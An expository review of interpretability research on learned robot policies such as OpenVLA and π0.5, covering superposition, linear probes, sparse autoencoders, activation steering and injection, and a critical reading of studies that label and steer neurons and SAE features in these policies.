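# Explaining learned robot policies, and why their internal values change meaning between tasks and robots

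## How a learned robot policy works and what explaining it would require

A robot policy is the function that maps what a robot senses, and any instruction it has received, to its next actions. Engineers long wrote these functions by hand, but a learned policy is a neural network fitted to recordings of the task. The network contains millions or billions of numbers that together can move the robot competently, but almost nobody can interpret them. Research on explaining these policies tries to establish what inside the network produced a given movement, and whether a person could use the answer. Most of its methods come from mechanistic interpretability, the study of the internal computations of neural networks, which developed through work on image classifiers and language models. Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*,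 described their work as the first attempt to apply those methods to large robotics models.

Most of the policies under study are vision-language-action models, or VLAs. A VLA begins as a pretrained model of images and text, which its developers train further to output robot actions. Two VLAs come up often. OpenVLA has seven billion parameters, and its developers trained it on 970,000 recorded demonstrations from a range of robots (*OpenVLA*, 2024). Anyone can download it. π0.5, from the company Physical Intelligence, adds a separate component for generating movement. In *π0.5* (2025), Black, Brown and colleagues used it to clean kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data.

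Experiments on the internals of these policies mostly run in simulation, on a benchmark called LIBERO. *LIBERO* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) provides 130 manipulation tasks in four suites, with 50 human demonstrations for each task. For real robots, a common resource is DROID, a dataset of 76,000 demonstrations, or 350 hours of movement, across 564 scenes and 86 tasks (*DROID*, 2024).

### From a command to a movement

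*Dynamic Mixture of Progressive Parameter-Efficient Expert Library for Lifelong Robot Learning* (2025) lists "Put the bowl on the plate" among the LIBERO instructions. It belongs to LIBERO-Goal, a suite of ten tasks that share the same objects in the same arrangement and differ only in what the robot should do with them. Suppose OpenVLA receives this instruction and a camera image of the table.

The policy divides the image into a grid of small patches. Two pretrained vision networks turn each patch into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and a small projector network converts these vectors into the format that the language model accepts. A lookup table converts each word or word fragment into a vector. The policy then treats patch and word vectors alike, joining them into one long sequence in which each place is a token position. This sequence enters the backbone, the part of a VLA that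 processes images and text. In OpenVLA, the backbone is the language model Llama 2.

The backbone is a transformer, a stack of layers that each update the row of vectors. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a long survey of mechanistic interpretability, describes the two operations in each layer. Attention moves information between positions, so the vector at the word "bowl" can take in information from the patches where the bowl appears. A feed-forward block then transforms the vector at each position separately. Each operation adds its result to the vector already there, and researchers call the running total that passes up through the stack the residual stream.

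At its final layer, OpenVLA outputs tokens as a language model does, but 256 rarely used vocabulary entries now stand for levels of movement. Seven of these tokens make one action. π0.5 instead uses an action expert, a separate, smaller set of parameters that handles only the action positions. The expert starts from random noise and refines it in ten steps into a short run of movements. The design comes from an earlier policy, π0, whose expert has 300 million of the 3.3 billion parameters, according to *π0* (2024). The robot carries out the movements, the camera takes a new image, and the cycle repeats until the attempt, called an episode, ends with the bowl on the plate or reaches its step limit.

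A hand-built planner, by contrast, would store the goal of the same command as a symbolic statement, On(bowl, plate), along with a list of actions and their preconditions. The robot must be holding an object to place it, and its gripper must be empty to grasp one. To find out why the gripper had just opened above the plate, someone could look up that step in the plan and read the condition it served. Barez and colleagues cite MYCIN, a rule-based medical program of the 1970s with this kind of explanation system. Some symbolic robots could likewise report which unmet condition had made them refuse a command. Such a planner can still be wrong, for instance when its vision module has recorded the bowl as held after it has slipped, but someone inspecting the planner could find the faulty record.

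The LIBERO simulator stores each task's goal as predicates of the form On(A, B) and checks them to decide whether the robot has succeeded. The policy never receives these predicates, only pixels, words and perhaps the positions of the robot's joints. If anything inside the policy tracks whether A is on B, it has no label.

### Parameters and activations

The numbers inside a VLA come in two kinds. A parameter, or weight, is a number that training fixes and that stays the same for every input. An activation is a number that the network computes afresh for each input at a given layer. Häon and colleagues write the feed-forward block in a way that shows both at once:

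FFN(x) = Σᵢ fᵢ(x) · wᵢ

Here x is the vector that arrives at the block, each wᵢ is a row of parameters, and fᵢ(x) is the activation that sets how much of that row goes into the output. Slide the bowl five centimetres to the left and every wᵢ stays as it was, while many of the fᵢ(x) change. (Further training, on a new robot for example, changes the wᵢ as well.)

A researcher can therefore study parameters with the robot switched off. She can learn how a certain row would push the output if it were active. To find out whether it was active when the gripper missed a bowl, she needs the activations from that episode, and so a recording of it.

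### What the training rewards

Developers typically train VLAs by imitation. People steer a robot through a task by remote control, and training then adjusts the parameters, θ, so as to make the recorded movements more probable. Black and colleagues give the objective as

maximise over θ: E [ log π_θ(a | o, ℓ) ]

where a is the run of actions in the demonstration, o is what the robot's cameras and joint sensors recorded, ℓ is the instruction, and E stands for the average over the dataset. OpenVLA's developers compute the training error on the action tokens and on nothing else.

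This formula doesn't include the demonstrator's reasons for moving as she did. Two networks that assign the same probabilities to the same movements get the same score, even if one locates the bowl and the other repeats a path to where the bowl usually stood. The two are especially hard to tell apart on LIBERO-Goal, because its objects are arranged the same way in every task.

Training can still produce something like a reason inside the policy. If the demonstrations put the bowl in enough different places, the policy may only be able to match them well by finding the bowl in the image. Häon and colleagues also report that internal directions they associate with words such as "slow" affect how fast the arm moves, although no part of the training concerned what the action tokens mean. But the objective never requires a stored reason, so nobody can assume one is there.

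π0.5 complicates the picture a little. Its training data include short descriptions of subtasks that people wrote by hand, and at run time the policy first produces a text such as "pick up the plate" and then computes its movements from that text in place of the original command. This is the closest these policies come to a stated intention. Yet the text names the next step and gives no ground for choosing it, and what training rewards is agreement with the annotators. How far the movements depend on the text is something only an experiment can settle.

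### Causes, reasons and stories told afterwards

When a robot's gripper closes just short of a bowl, the policy may have located the bowl incorrectly, or it may have located it correctly and closed the gripper too early. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) uses this failure to show how little an onlooker can learn, since the two errors look the same on video.

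Here, a cause of a robot's movement is any part of the policy's computation that, if changed, would have changed the movement. A movement has many causes, and most are of no use to a person. For example, the gripper may have closed because one coordinate in the fourteenth layer rose above 0.3, but an operator who learned this would still not know whether to move the lamp, remount the camera or collect more demonstrations. A reason is something the operator could act on, such as an error of four centimetres in the policy's internal estimate of the bowl's position.

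Someone can also supply an explanation after the event. A language model shown the video may well write "the robot misjudged the distance because of glare on the bowl". That reason sounds plausible and could be right by luck, but it has no connection to the policy's activations, since the same video would have yielded the same sentence if the policy had simply closed the gripper early.

A faithful explanation of a robot's action identifies what inside the network produced it. This can be tested by changing the identified cause and checking whether the robot's movement changes as the explanation implies. To be useful as well as faithful, an explanation has to identify a cause that is also a reason for the action, which is difficult because the causes are encoded in unlabelled numbers.

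### Superposition, or why a single coordinate has no fixed meaning

Ahmed and colleagues state that no single coordinate of a VLA's activation vector has a meaning a person could name, so labeling the activations one coordinate at a time would not work. They attribute this to superposition, in which a layer represents more quantities than it has coordinates, so each coordinate mixes several. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) introduced this account. It describes a feature as a direction in activation space, and a quantity that is present adds its direction, scaled by its strength, to the vector.

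A layer with two coordinates and three quantities is enough to show the effect. Let the quantities have these directions:

| Quantity | Direction |
|---|---|
| gripper closing | (1, 0) |
| arm descending | (−0.5, 0.87) |
| bowl held | (−0.5, −0.87) |

Drawn as arrows, they lie 120 degrees apart. A first coordinate of −0.5 could mean that the arm is descending or that the robot is holding the bowl. A researcher needs the second coordinate, 0.87 or −0.87, to tell which, so the meaning belongs to the whole vector.

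Decoding takes the dot product of the vector with each direction and sets negative results to zero. For (−0.5, 0.87), the dot products are −0.5 for the gripper closing, about 1 for the arm descending and about −0.5 for the bowl held, so only the value for the arm descending remains. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) writes the general form of this toy model as h = Wx for the packing and y = [Wᵀh + b]₊ for the decoding. The columns of W are the directions, b is an adjustable offset (zero in the example above), and the plus sign means that negative values are set to zero.

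The trick works only while few quantities are on. If the arm descends with the bowl in its gripper, the two directions add up to (−1, 0), and the decoder returns 0.5 for each, half the true value. If all three quantities are on, the vector is (0, 0), the same as when all are off. Even (1, 0) is ambiguous in principle, because the gripper closing at strength 2 with the other two quantities at strength 1 gives the same vector. We rule out that combination by assuming that most quantities are off most of the time.

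Elhage and colleagues found that small networks can store more quantities than they have coordinates if the quantities are rarely active together. They trained a network to represent five quantities, of unequal importance, with two coordinates. When the quantities were often active together, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each quantity was absent 80 percent of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 percent, it stored all five, as directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon. Real layers have room for far more quantities, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of coordinates.

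Superposition is a less certain explanation for robot policies than Ahmed and colleagues suggest. Barez and colleagues treat it as a hypothesis even for language models, and they point to work in which coordinates mixed several features although there were enough coordinates for each feature to have its own. Häon and colleagues chose to work with single neurons, reasoning that meaningful directions in many large models happen to line up with them. The mixing may therefore be a matter of degree, but it is common enough that a label on one coordinate needs its own evidence.

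### Four tools and what each can prove

We can test the methods on the same toy layer if we also assume that the next layer closes the gripper in proportion to the first coordinate and ignores the second.

A linear probe is a simple classifier or regression that tests whether a quantity can be read from activations. The researcher records activations over many frames, labels each frame (arm descending or not), fits a weighted sum of the coordinates that predicts the label, and checks it on held-out frames. *Representation in large language models* (2025) gives the example of a translation program. If a probe can tell from the first hidden layer whether the input was English or French, that layer carries the information, because otherwise the probe's error would stay high. In the toy layer, a probe can use the second coordinate to separate "arm descending" from "bowl held" without error, but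 the robot's movements don't depend on this difference because the next layer ignores that coordinate.

A probe can decode information from a network's activations even if the network does not use it. *What do your logits know?* (2026) treats it as well established that a probe measures whether information is available, not whether it plays a causal role. *Probing Classifiers* (2021) describes a common belief that linear probes, because they are so simple, find features the network itself uses, and cautions that some beliefs of this sort have better support than others. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) easily decoded the instruction from the activations of VLAs that relied largely on the scene whenever the scene alone made the task clear. A good probe may be enough for an alarm that only has to detect trouble, but it falls short as an explanation.

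A probe also finds only what the researcher thought to label. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, works without labels. It is a second network that rewrites an activation vector x as a sum of a few features from a large learned set. An encoder computes a strength fᵢ for each feature, zero for nearly all of them, and a decoder adds up the corresponding directions uᵢ, each of length one, to get a reconstruction x̂ (plus a constant, left out here). Ahmed and colleagues give the quantity that training minimises, which in simplified notation is

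loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · Σᵢ fᵢ

The squared term penalises a poor reconstruction. The sum penalises the use of many or strong features, and λ sets the weight of that penalty. In the toy layer, an SAE that has learned the three true directions rebuilds (−0.5, 0.87) with a single feature at strength 1, for a penalty of λ. An SAE that has learned directions along the axes needs two features, at strengths 0.5 and 0.87, for a penalty of 1.37λ. Both reconstructions are exact, so only the sparsity penalty differs, and it is lower for the direction that tracks one quantity.

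This loss doesn't measure what the policy does with the vector, so the SAE will faithfully rebuild the toy layer's second coordinate even though it has no effect on anything. A reconstruction can also be numerically close to the original but useless to the policy. Grant and colleagues averaged π0.5's activations over the 50 positions of an action run, trained SAEs on the averages and wrote the reconstructions back into the running policy. The SAEs accounted for more than 95 percent of the variance, but success on LIBERO fell from 89.9 to 3.3 percent. Feature names are even weaker evidence of what the policy does with a feature. Traditionally, a person looks at the frames where a feature is strongest and writes down what they have in common, which shows at best that the feature is active when the named thing is happening.

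Researchers test whether the policy acts through a feature by steering, which means changing chosen activations while the robot runs and observing how its behaviour changes. They can add a multiple of a direction v to the activation h, giving h + αv, or fix chosen activations at a constant value. If the arm goes down whenever researchers increase the "arm descending" feature, that is causal evidence, which neither a probe nor an SAE can provide.

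Steering results are still easy to over-read. In the toy layer, adding the "arm descending" direction lowers the first coordinate by 0.5, and the gripper closes less. This does not show that descending inhibits closing. Adding the "bowl held" direction has exactly the same effect, because the gripper responds only to the first coordinate, regardless of what the direction represents. Steering experiments therefore need controls. Ahmed and colleagues, for example, also clamp random features at equal magnitude to see whether those steer the arm too. Barez and colleagues warn that a push along one direction can disturb several features at once or work through a pathway the network does not normally use, and that a direction that works on one task may fail on another. Steering also shows what can move the arm, not what did move it in an ordinary episode. Removing a feature gives evidence about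 what did, but a removal without effect proves little, because transformers often hold the same information in several places.

Activation injection changes much more at once. The researcher records a policy's activations throughout one successful episode, A, then starts another episode, B, and at each step t overwrites the activations of chosen layers with those from the same step of A:

H_t(B) ← H_t(A)

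The rest of the network runs as usual. Grant and colleagues adapted the method from language models, where researchers had copied activations from one pass through the network into another, and extended it to whole episodes. If the robot in B now behaves as it did in A, the transplanted activations were enough to reproduce the behaviour. A well-chosen B can also show what kind of information they carried. For example, if the bowl is somewhere else in B and the robot goes to its new place, the activations carried something like a goal, which the rest of the network applied to the new scene. If the robot reaches for the old place, they carried a path.

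Injection provides little detail. It transfers the toy layer's used and ignored coordinates together, so it cannot separate their effects. A replay also reveals less about the policy when the overwritten layers are closer to the output. Overwriting the entire last layer would almost guarantee the recorded movements, however the earlier layers had processed the bowl and the plate.

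## Reading words off the weights of OpenVLA and π0

Probes, sparse autoencoders and activation injection all need recordings of the policy running, and robot recordings are hard to collect. To avoid needing them, Häon and colleagues used a technique that Geva and colleagues had developed for language models in 2022. It uses only the model's parameters to label each neuron of a feed-forward block with the words that neuron makes more likely. With these labels, a researcher could find the neurons for "slow" without running the policy, then increase their activations to see whether the robot slows down.

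### From a row of parameters to a word

The method starts from the feed-forward sum Σᵢ fᵢ(x) · wᵢ. Häon and colleagues call the fixed rows wᵢ value vectors, and OpenVLA has about 352,000 of them. Each value vector has as many coordinates as the residual stream, because the block adds its output there. At the top of the stack, the policy multiplies the residual stream by a matrix U with one row per vocabulary entry. This gives every token a score, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. A researcher can put a single value vector through the same step:

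pᵢ = softmax(U wᵢ)

The tokens with the highest probabilities in pᵢ become the label of neuron i. Here is the calculation for a vocabulary of four tokens and the value vector w = (1.5, 0):

| Token | Row of U | Score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| "up" | (2, 0) | 3 | 66% |
| an action token | (1.5, 1) | 2.25 | 31% |
| "mug" | (0, 2) | 0 | 3% |
| "down" | (−2, 0) | −3 | under 1% |

This neuron gets the label "up". Some real vectors look much like it. Häon and colleagues list one for "up" in OpenVLA whose top token is the word itself and whose second is an action token. Others are cleaner, with five spellings of "up" as their top five tokens. In π0, they found a vector for toughness and strength in layer 15 and one for Spanish given names in layer 18.

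The label describes what the neuron adds when its activation is positive. In these policies, the activation is a product of two terms and can be negative. At an activation of −1, the toy neuron would give "down" a probability of about 95 percent. The label also leaves out what later layers do with the vector, and this omission matters more for neurons in earlier layers.

The policy also has to choose its actions from the vocabulary. OpenVLA does, but the original π0 generates movements with an action expert, so Häon and colleagues ran their fine-tuning comparison and robot trials on π0-FAST, a variant that outputs action tokens. Most current generalist VLAs add an action expert, according to *Physical AI* (2026). Ahmed and colleagues report that activation vectors in π0.5 have 1,024 coordinates in the expert and 2,048 in the backbone. The expert's value vectors are therefore too short to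 multiply by U. The method can still label the backbone of such a policy, but not the action expert that generates the movement.

### What robot training leaves in place

To test whether robot training erases the words, Häon and colleagues drew ten random value vectors from each of the 18 layers of PaliGemma, the pretrained model of images and text behind π0, and ten from each layer of π0 itself. They counted a vector as patterned if at least four of its top 30 tokens had something in common, and as semantic if the pattern went beyond spelling or syntax. Both kinds were about as common in π0 as in PaliGemma, even though robot training rewards only the right action tokens.

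Four in 30 is a low threshold, and a person decides what counts as "in common". The paper does not report a rate for random directions, which would show how often people find a pattern in noise. It also compares two random samples, so it cannot show whether any particular neuron kept its label.

Häon and colleagues say that training "rewired" under 25 percent of neurons for action prediction, but they don't define "rewired". Their closest measurement is the share of action tokens among each vector's top 100 tokens, which is highest in the last layer and at least a few percent in every layer, for both OpenVLA and π0. Even a few percent is above chance for OpenVLA, where 256 of the 32,000 vocabulary entries, or 0.8 percent, stand for actions. Häon and colleagues infer that VLAs refine their movements from the earliest layers on, with no switch from processing the task to computing control.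 That conclusion seems too strong to me if it rests on token counts alone, because the label of an early vector doesn't account for most of the network.

Further training on one robot changed much less. Häon and colleagues compared the top-100 lists of π0-FAST before and after fine-tuning on DROID. The tokens whose frequency changed most were almost all action tokens. The original policy's vectors were spread fairly evenly across these tokens, but the fine-tuned policy used some of them much more often than others. Common words from the DROID instructions became 1.2 times as frequent on average, with an average z-score (the change relative to the variation expected by chance) of only 1.0.

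A word can remain readable in the weights because the policy uses it, or because removing it would not have reduced the training loss. A vector that hardly affects movement can therefore keep its old label indefinitely, and the Spanish given names are a likely example. Häon and colleagues acknowledge that their counts don't establish a causal link.

Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-Trace*, studied what training preserves by looking at activations. They gave the same images and sentences to three versions of each policy: the pretrained model, the VLA trained from it, and the VLA fine-tuned on LIBERO. In each layer they averaged the activations over the image positions, over the text positions, and over both together. They compared the versions with a measure called centred kernel alignment:

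CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

Each row of X is the averaged activation for one input in one version, and the same row of Y is the activation for that input in the other version. Each column of X and Y has its mean subtracted. The bars denote the square root of the sum of squared entries. A value near 1 means that inputs with similar activations in one version also have similar activations in the other.

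Training changed the text representations most in π0.5, while OpenVLA largely kept its text representations and reorganised the visual and joint ones. Shi and colleagues had no random baseline for the measure, and they rely on such comparisons rather than on the absolute values.

The result for π0.5 may be compatible with the surviving words in π0, even though both policies were built on PaliGemma. A policy can keep its value vectors, and therefore every label, while the activations that weight them change completely. CKA would also stay at 1 if training rotated all activation vectors in the same way, but the words that U assigns to them would change. Neither group applied both methods to one policy, so we can't yet say how much of the difference comes from the methods.

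Shi and colleagues also tested whether the policies need the text when they generate an action. They blocked attention from the action positions to other parts of the input and measured success on four LIBERO suites. For π0.5, blocking the image cut average success from 96.9 to 1.0 percent, while blocking the instruction words cut it only to 95.6. Success fell to 40.0 percent when they instead stopped image and text positions from exchanging information earlier, which shows that the policy had already used the words before generating the action. OpenVLA failed every episode without access to its text, but that text includes a fixed question around the instruction, so the failure doesn't show that OpenVLA was reading the task words.

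### Turning up "fast" and "slow"

To look for a causal link, Häon and colleagues steered the policies. They picked a set of neurons by label and fixed their activations at a constant α.

The first test used OpenVLA on LIBERO-Long, a suite of ten long tasks. The team picked "fast" and "slow" sets of neurons by hand, with 10 or 20 neurons in each set. They tried six values of α from 2 to 20 and ran ten episodes per task in each configuration. The gripper moved 27.73 percent further on average with the "fast" sets than with the "slow" sets, and up to 148.54 percent further in some configurations. All ten matched comparisons were statistically significant, with effect sizes from −0.091 to 1.419 standard deviations.

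The negative end of that range means that in at least one comparison the "fast" set produced less movement than the "slow" set, although Häon and colleagues describe the direction as consistent. They also compared "fast" only with "slow", not with an unsteered robot, so the gap could come entirely from the "slow" neurons reducing the arm's movement.

Häon and colleagues also tested where in the network steering works. They grouped vectors by the similarity of their labels and steered with "up" groups from the first half of the layers, the second half, or all of them. Average displacement along the y axis was 0.007 for the early vectors, 0.086 for the late ones and 0.098 for the full set. The early vectors labelled "up" had almost no effect, which fits the worry that labels are least reliable far from the output. The choice of axis is puzzling, however, because Ahmed and colleagues, who worked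 with the same policy and benchmark, treat movement along y and upward movement as separate concepts. If the two teams used the same axes, this test measured sideways motion.

The real-robot trials used a UR5 arm, which was not in π0-FAST's training data, so Häon and colleagues fine-tuned the policy on their own demonstrations. In 75 of these, the arm carried a toy penguin to a basket at a low, medium or high height. In another 120, it carried a toy seal to a plate at a slow, medium or fast speed. The instructions never mentioned height or speed, so the policy had no labelled examples of either. For each steering direction, the team chose the six value vectors whose top ten tokens contained the most keywords and set their activations to 10. They compared this with no steering, with six random vectors, and with adding words to the instruction, such as "low place penguin in basket".

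Over ten attempts per condition, the "low" set gave the lowest lifts. The "high" set gave about the same lifts as no steering. The random vectors made little difference, and the extra words had a weaker effect than steering.

In the speed test, the team computed actions for every condition at each step but executed only the unsteered ones, so all conditions received the same images. Here too, "slow" made the predicted movements smaller and "fast" left them about the same size. Because the steered policy never controlled the arm, the trial doesn't show whether a slowed robot would still have delivered the seal.

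Häon and colleagues suggest that the unsteered policy may already count as high and fast. They could be right, but two of the four labels still have no visible effect. Both the random and prompt comparisons were weak. The random comparison used a single draw of six vectors, and the words added in the prompt comparison made the commands ungrammatical and unlike anything in the fine-tuning data.

### Whether the label explains the movement

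"Low" lowered the arm and "slow" shortened its steps, while random vectors did neither, which supports the labels. The match between word and movement is unlikely to be pure chance, but it could still arise without the policy using the word's meaning.

PaliGemma and Llama 2 learned most of their vocabulary from text and images, before training on any robot data. When a VLA chooses a movement, the score for "up" has no direct effect, because the robot can't execute a word. A vector directly affects the choice only by changing the scores of action tokens. In the toy example, steering at α = 10 adds 22.5 to the action token's score, whatever that token makes the arm do. The vector's label could therefore reflect only what it learned in pretraining, even if robot training had given it a different use. Häon and colleagues could test this by removing the action-token part of each vector and steering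 with the remainder. Two of the vectors they used on the UR5, one for "slow" and one for "fast", have action tokens among their top ten tokens.

A second problem is that the hand-picked sets mix concepts. Three of the six vectors in the "slow" set are about safety, with top tokens such as "safe" and "safely". In the "low" set, one vector's top tokens alternate between "low" and "high", and another's mix "low", "medium" and "high". Such a vector might represent height in general, or levels of anything. When the whole set lowers the arm, it is unclear which vectors caused the movement and which of their top tokens describe that effect.

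Babu, Kotevska and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models*, also had to discard neurons by hand when their top tokens pointed to unrelated concepts. They then tested fixed-strength steering on OpenVLA, aiming to raise the arm or speed it up. Their own selection method searches for neurons near six direction words, so the neurons may differ from those of Häon and colleagues. Strengths of 5 and 10 barely changed average height or speed. The table gives the results at 20, with the unsteered value first in each cell:

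| LIBERO suite | Height (m) | Success with height steering | Speed (cm/s) | Success with speed steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 0.83 → 0.72 | 58% → 10% | 11.3 → 12.7 | 58% → 1.5% |
| Goal | 1.06 → 1.04 | 77.5% → 41% | 14.0 → 14.5 | 77.5% → 2.5% |
| Object | 0.21 → 0.20 | 72% → 33.5% | 14.2 → 10.2 | 72% → 2.5% |
| Spatial | 1.07 → 1.06 | 78% → 25% | 17.5 → 11.9 | 78% → 1% |

Steering for height lowered the average height in all four suites, and steering for speed slowed the arm in two. Averages are a crude measure here, since an arm spends much of an episode near the table or nearly still. A measure restricted to movement above 20 cm/s rose in every suite. On a different set of simulated tasks, average speed rose from 16.9 to 25.2 cm/s, while success fell from 40 to 14.9 percent. The steering clearly affects how the robot moves, but at this strength it mostly stops the robot from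 doing its task. Häon and colleagues used strengths up to 20 on LIBERO-Long and reported displacement without success rates, so some of their 27.73 percent may come from robots that were no longer completing tasks.

Babu and colleagues argue that a neuron labeled "fast" in OpenVLA can at most make the next step larger. The policy computes each action from the current image alone, so it cannot determine how fast the arm is moving.

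Ahmed and colleagues instead checked when each feed-forward neuron is active. On episodes not used to name the neurons, no neuron in OpenVLA reliably matched a single concept on their list. This doesn't refute the steering results, because their test concerns the activations fᵢ(x), while the vocabulary label and the steering concern the value vectors wᵢ. A neuron could push the arm down whenever someone forces it on, yet be active in many unrelated situations in ordinary episodes, as superposition would predict. Their list for OpenVLA also omits speed, though it covers directions of movement, the gripper and contact with objects. Still, the finding leaves explanations without a step they need. To say that the robot slowed down because its "slow" neuron was active, we would have to know what that neuron's activity indicates in an ordinary episode, and neither the label nor the steering establishes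 this.

Häon and colleagues found that the meaning of a value vector can shift between models and tasks, so a vector aligned with "up" in one context may behave differently in another. The label depends only on the policy's parameters, so it stays the same when one policy is used for two tasks. Any difference in the vector's behavior must come from the activations it is combined with in each task. Between two robots, the difference can also come from the software that scales action tokens into movements.

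## Whether a feature means the same thing in different tasks

The names of sparse autoencoder (SAE) features, unlike the vocabulary labels of value vectors, come from the moments when the features are active, so researchers can check the names again in every new task. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models* (Swann, McGranahan and colleagues, 2026) examined π0.5 and OpenVLA and classed almost all the features it found as memorized, meaning tied to particular episodes or scenes. Ahmed and colleagues argue that this result comes from how Swann's team trained its SAEs and named the features. Using a different procedure, called MIND, they report many features whose names still hold in episodes not used to name them.

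### Counting the episodes in which a feature is active

Swann and colleagues ran the policies on recorded demonstrations and saved the activations of several layers. They used 1,693 LIBERO episodes covering 40 tasks and a random sample of 2,000 DROID episodes with 1,545 different instructions. At every time step, a backbone layer of π0.5 produces one vector for each of 768 image patches and one for each piece of the instruction. The team averaged these into a single vector per step, partly because storing them separately would have taken about 3.5 terabytes for one layer on DROID. They trained an SAE on the averages, with as many features as the vector has coordinates (2,048 in the backbone).

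Four statistics describe when a feature is active:

- Episode coverage, c, is the share of all episodes in which the feature is active at least once.
- Onset count, o, is the number of times the feature switches on during an episode.
- Relative run length, ℓ, is how long it stays on each time, as a fraction of the episode.
- Peak activation, a, is its highest value in an episode.

The last three are averages over the episodes in which the feature is active. Suppose a feature is active for ten steps at each grasp, and the robot picks up two objects in an episode of 200 steps. The feature's onset count is 2 and its relative run length is 0.05. A feature that responds to the look of one particular kitchen stays active throughout an episode there, so its onset count and relative run length are both 1. In a dataset with hundreds of scenes, its coverage is close to zero.

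The team then labelled 30 features by hand, half of them general and half memorized, and fitted a logistic regression to the four statistics. They did this separately for each dataset. For LIBERO the result was

P(general) = σ(−4.20 + 1.89·o + 1.80·c + 0.52·a − 0.36·ℓ)

where σ converts a score into a probability, and a score above zero gives more than one half. When the team predicted each labelled feature from the other 29, the LIBERO classifier was right every time and the DROID classifier missed one. They had left out features they found ambiguous, however, so this accuracy applies only to clear cases. Over several layers of each policy, the classifiers gave these totals:

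| Policy and recordings | Features | General | Memorized |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, LIBERO | 7,175 | 188 | 97.4% |
| π0.5, DROID | 6,649 | 719 | 89.2% |
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-Goal | 9,389 | 42 | 99.6% |

A memorized feature can still be easy to interpret. The team inspected 120 random features, 20 from each of six layers, and judged that 95 were active at a recognisable event or visual state. Most of these 95 must be memorized, since nearly all features are.

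The general features of π0.5 follow the phases of moving an object. On LIBERO, one is active at the grasp and again at the placement, so it switches on twice in a task with one object and four times in a task with two. Another is active while the arm carries the object and grows stronger as the arm nears the goal. A third is active before the grasp, when the gripper is above the object. Each was active in more than 99 percent of episodes, whatever the scene or object.

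Swann and colleagues steered with the pre-grasp and transport features in three tasks each, adding the feature's direction to the activation at every token position from the tenth step on. Turning up the pre-grasp feature made the robot move to the object and hover above it without picking it up. Turning up the transport feature made it skip the grasp and go straight to where the object belonged, in one case pushing a basket out of the way. The robot went to the goal of whichever task it was doing, so the transport direction doesn't stand for one fixed movement.

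This is good evidence that two features have much the same effect in different tasks. But Swann and colleagues don't say how many attempts they made, and they report that many features with clear activation patterns had weak or unpredictable effects when steered. Grant and colleagues cite a later version of the work with tests on a real robot, where steering SAE features of π0.5 influenced which object the robot chose when the instruction was empty.

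### What counts as memorized

The 97 percent for LIBERO depends heavily on the onset count. Swann and colleagues themselves point to a feature that is active in 73 percent of LIBERO episodes, always within the first 20 steps and in every kind of scene. It probably tracks the arm's starting pose. It switches on once per episode (o = 1, c = 0.732, a = 0.037, ℓ = 0.127), and its score is

−4.20 + 1.89 + 1.32 + 0.02 − 0.05 = −1.02

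This gives the feature a 27 percent probability of being general, so it counts as memorized. Even if it were active in every episode, its score would be negative. On LIBERO, a feature that switches on only once per episode can hardly ever count as general, although some events that matter in every task, such as the start of the task, happen only once.

The DROID classifier gives more weight to coverage and less to onsets. It would compute a probability of 64 percent from the same four numbers and class the feature as general. Some of the gap between 97 and 89 percent could come from the difference between the two formulas, though Swann and colleagues attribute it to DROID's greater variety. Their evidence that fine-tuning itself narrows the features is cleaner, because it compares checkpoints of one policy on one dataset. Coverage fell and run length rose during fine-tuning on DROID, but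 the median probability of being general fell only from 19.0 percent after 10,000 steps to 18.1 percent after 90,000.

Coverage also depends on both how stable a feature's meaning is and how common its subject is. One DROID feature is active when the robot grasps a lid, whether it belongs to a metal pot or a paper cup. The feature is active in 116 of the 135 episodes whose instruction mentions a lid, and in 336 others, including some where the robot has to open a pot. The classifier classes it as memorized because lids are rare in the dataset and the feature stays on for almost the whole episode. Conversely, the pre-grasp feature has nearly complete coverage even though it becomes active again after a placement if the arm returns to vertical, when no grasp is coming.

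The 99.6 percent figure for OpenVLA is also hard to interpret, because Swann and colleagues name a checkpoint fine-tuned on LIBERO-Spatial but take their recordings from LIBERO-Goal. If both details are right, the figure describes a policy processing tasks it was not fine-tuned for.

### Names that have to hold in new episodes

Ahmed and colleagues trained their SAEs on the vector at each token position separately. Averaging the positions together would hide a feature that is active only where the policy outputs its gripper command, because hundreds of the other positions are image patches. For OpenVLA, they used layer 20 and a dictionary of 16,384 features, four times the number of coordinates in each vector, with about 50 features active at each position.

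They also named the features by a fixed rule. Before examining any of them, they drew up a list of concepts. State concepts describe the situation, such as the bowl being grasped, and decision concepts describe the coming action, such as the gripper closing next. The simulator labels every frame with these concepts. For each pair of a feature and a concept, the team computed

precision = (cases with feature active and concept true) / (cases with feature active)

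recall = (cases with feature active and concept true) / (cases with concept true)

A feature is named after a concept if its precision for that concept is at least 0.9, its recall is at least 0.05 and it has been active at least 50 times. If several concepts qualify, the one with the highest recall becomes the name. The test is repeated with four thresholds for what counts as active, from zero to 30 percent of the feature's maximum.

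The minimum recall for naming a feature is low. Suppose there are 2,000 frames in which the gripper is about to close, and a feature is active in 100 of them and in 10 other frames. Its precision is 0.91 and its recall is 0.05. It is labeled "gripper closing next" even though it is inactive in 95 percent of the frames in which the gripper is about to close.

Each name must then meet the same thresholds in new episodes. The feature must be active in at least five of them, and no single episode may supply more than half of its activity. In each LIBERO suite, the team fitted the SAE and chose the names on nine tasks, using 12 of 20 starting states. They tested the names at the other eight states and on a tenth task they had not used. At the new starting states, 15 to 31 decision features and 13 to 28 state features kept their names, depending on the suite. Some features of both kinds also kept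 their names on the tenth task. Under the same rule, no raw coordinates, random directions or SAE features from an untrained OpenVLA kept a name, so the low recall threshold does not explain the names.

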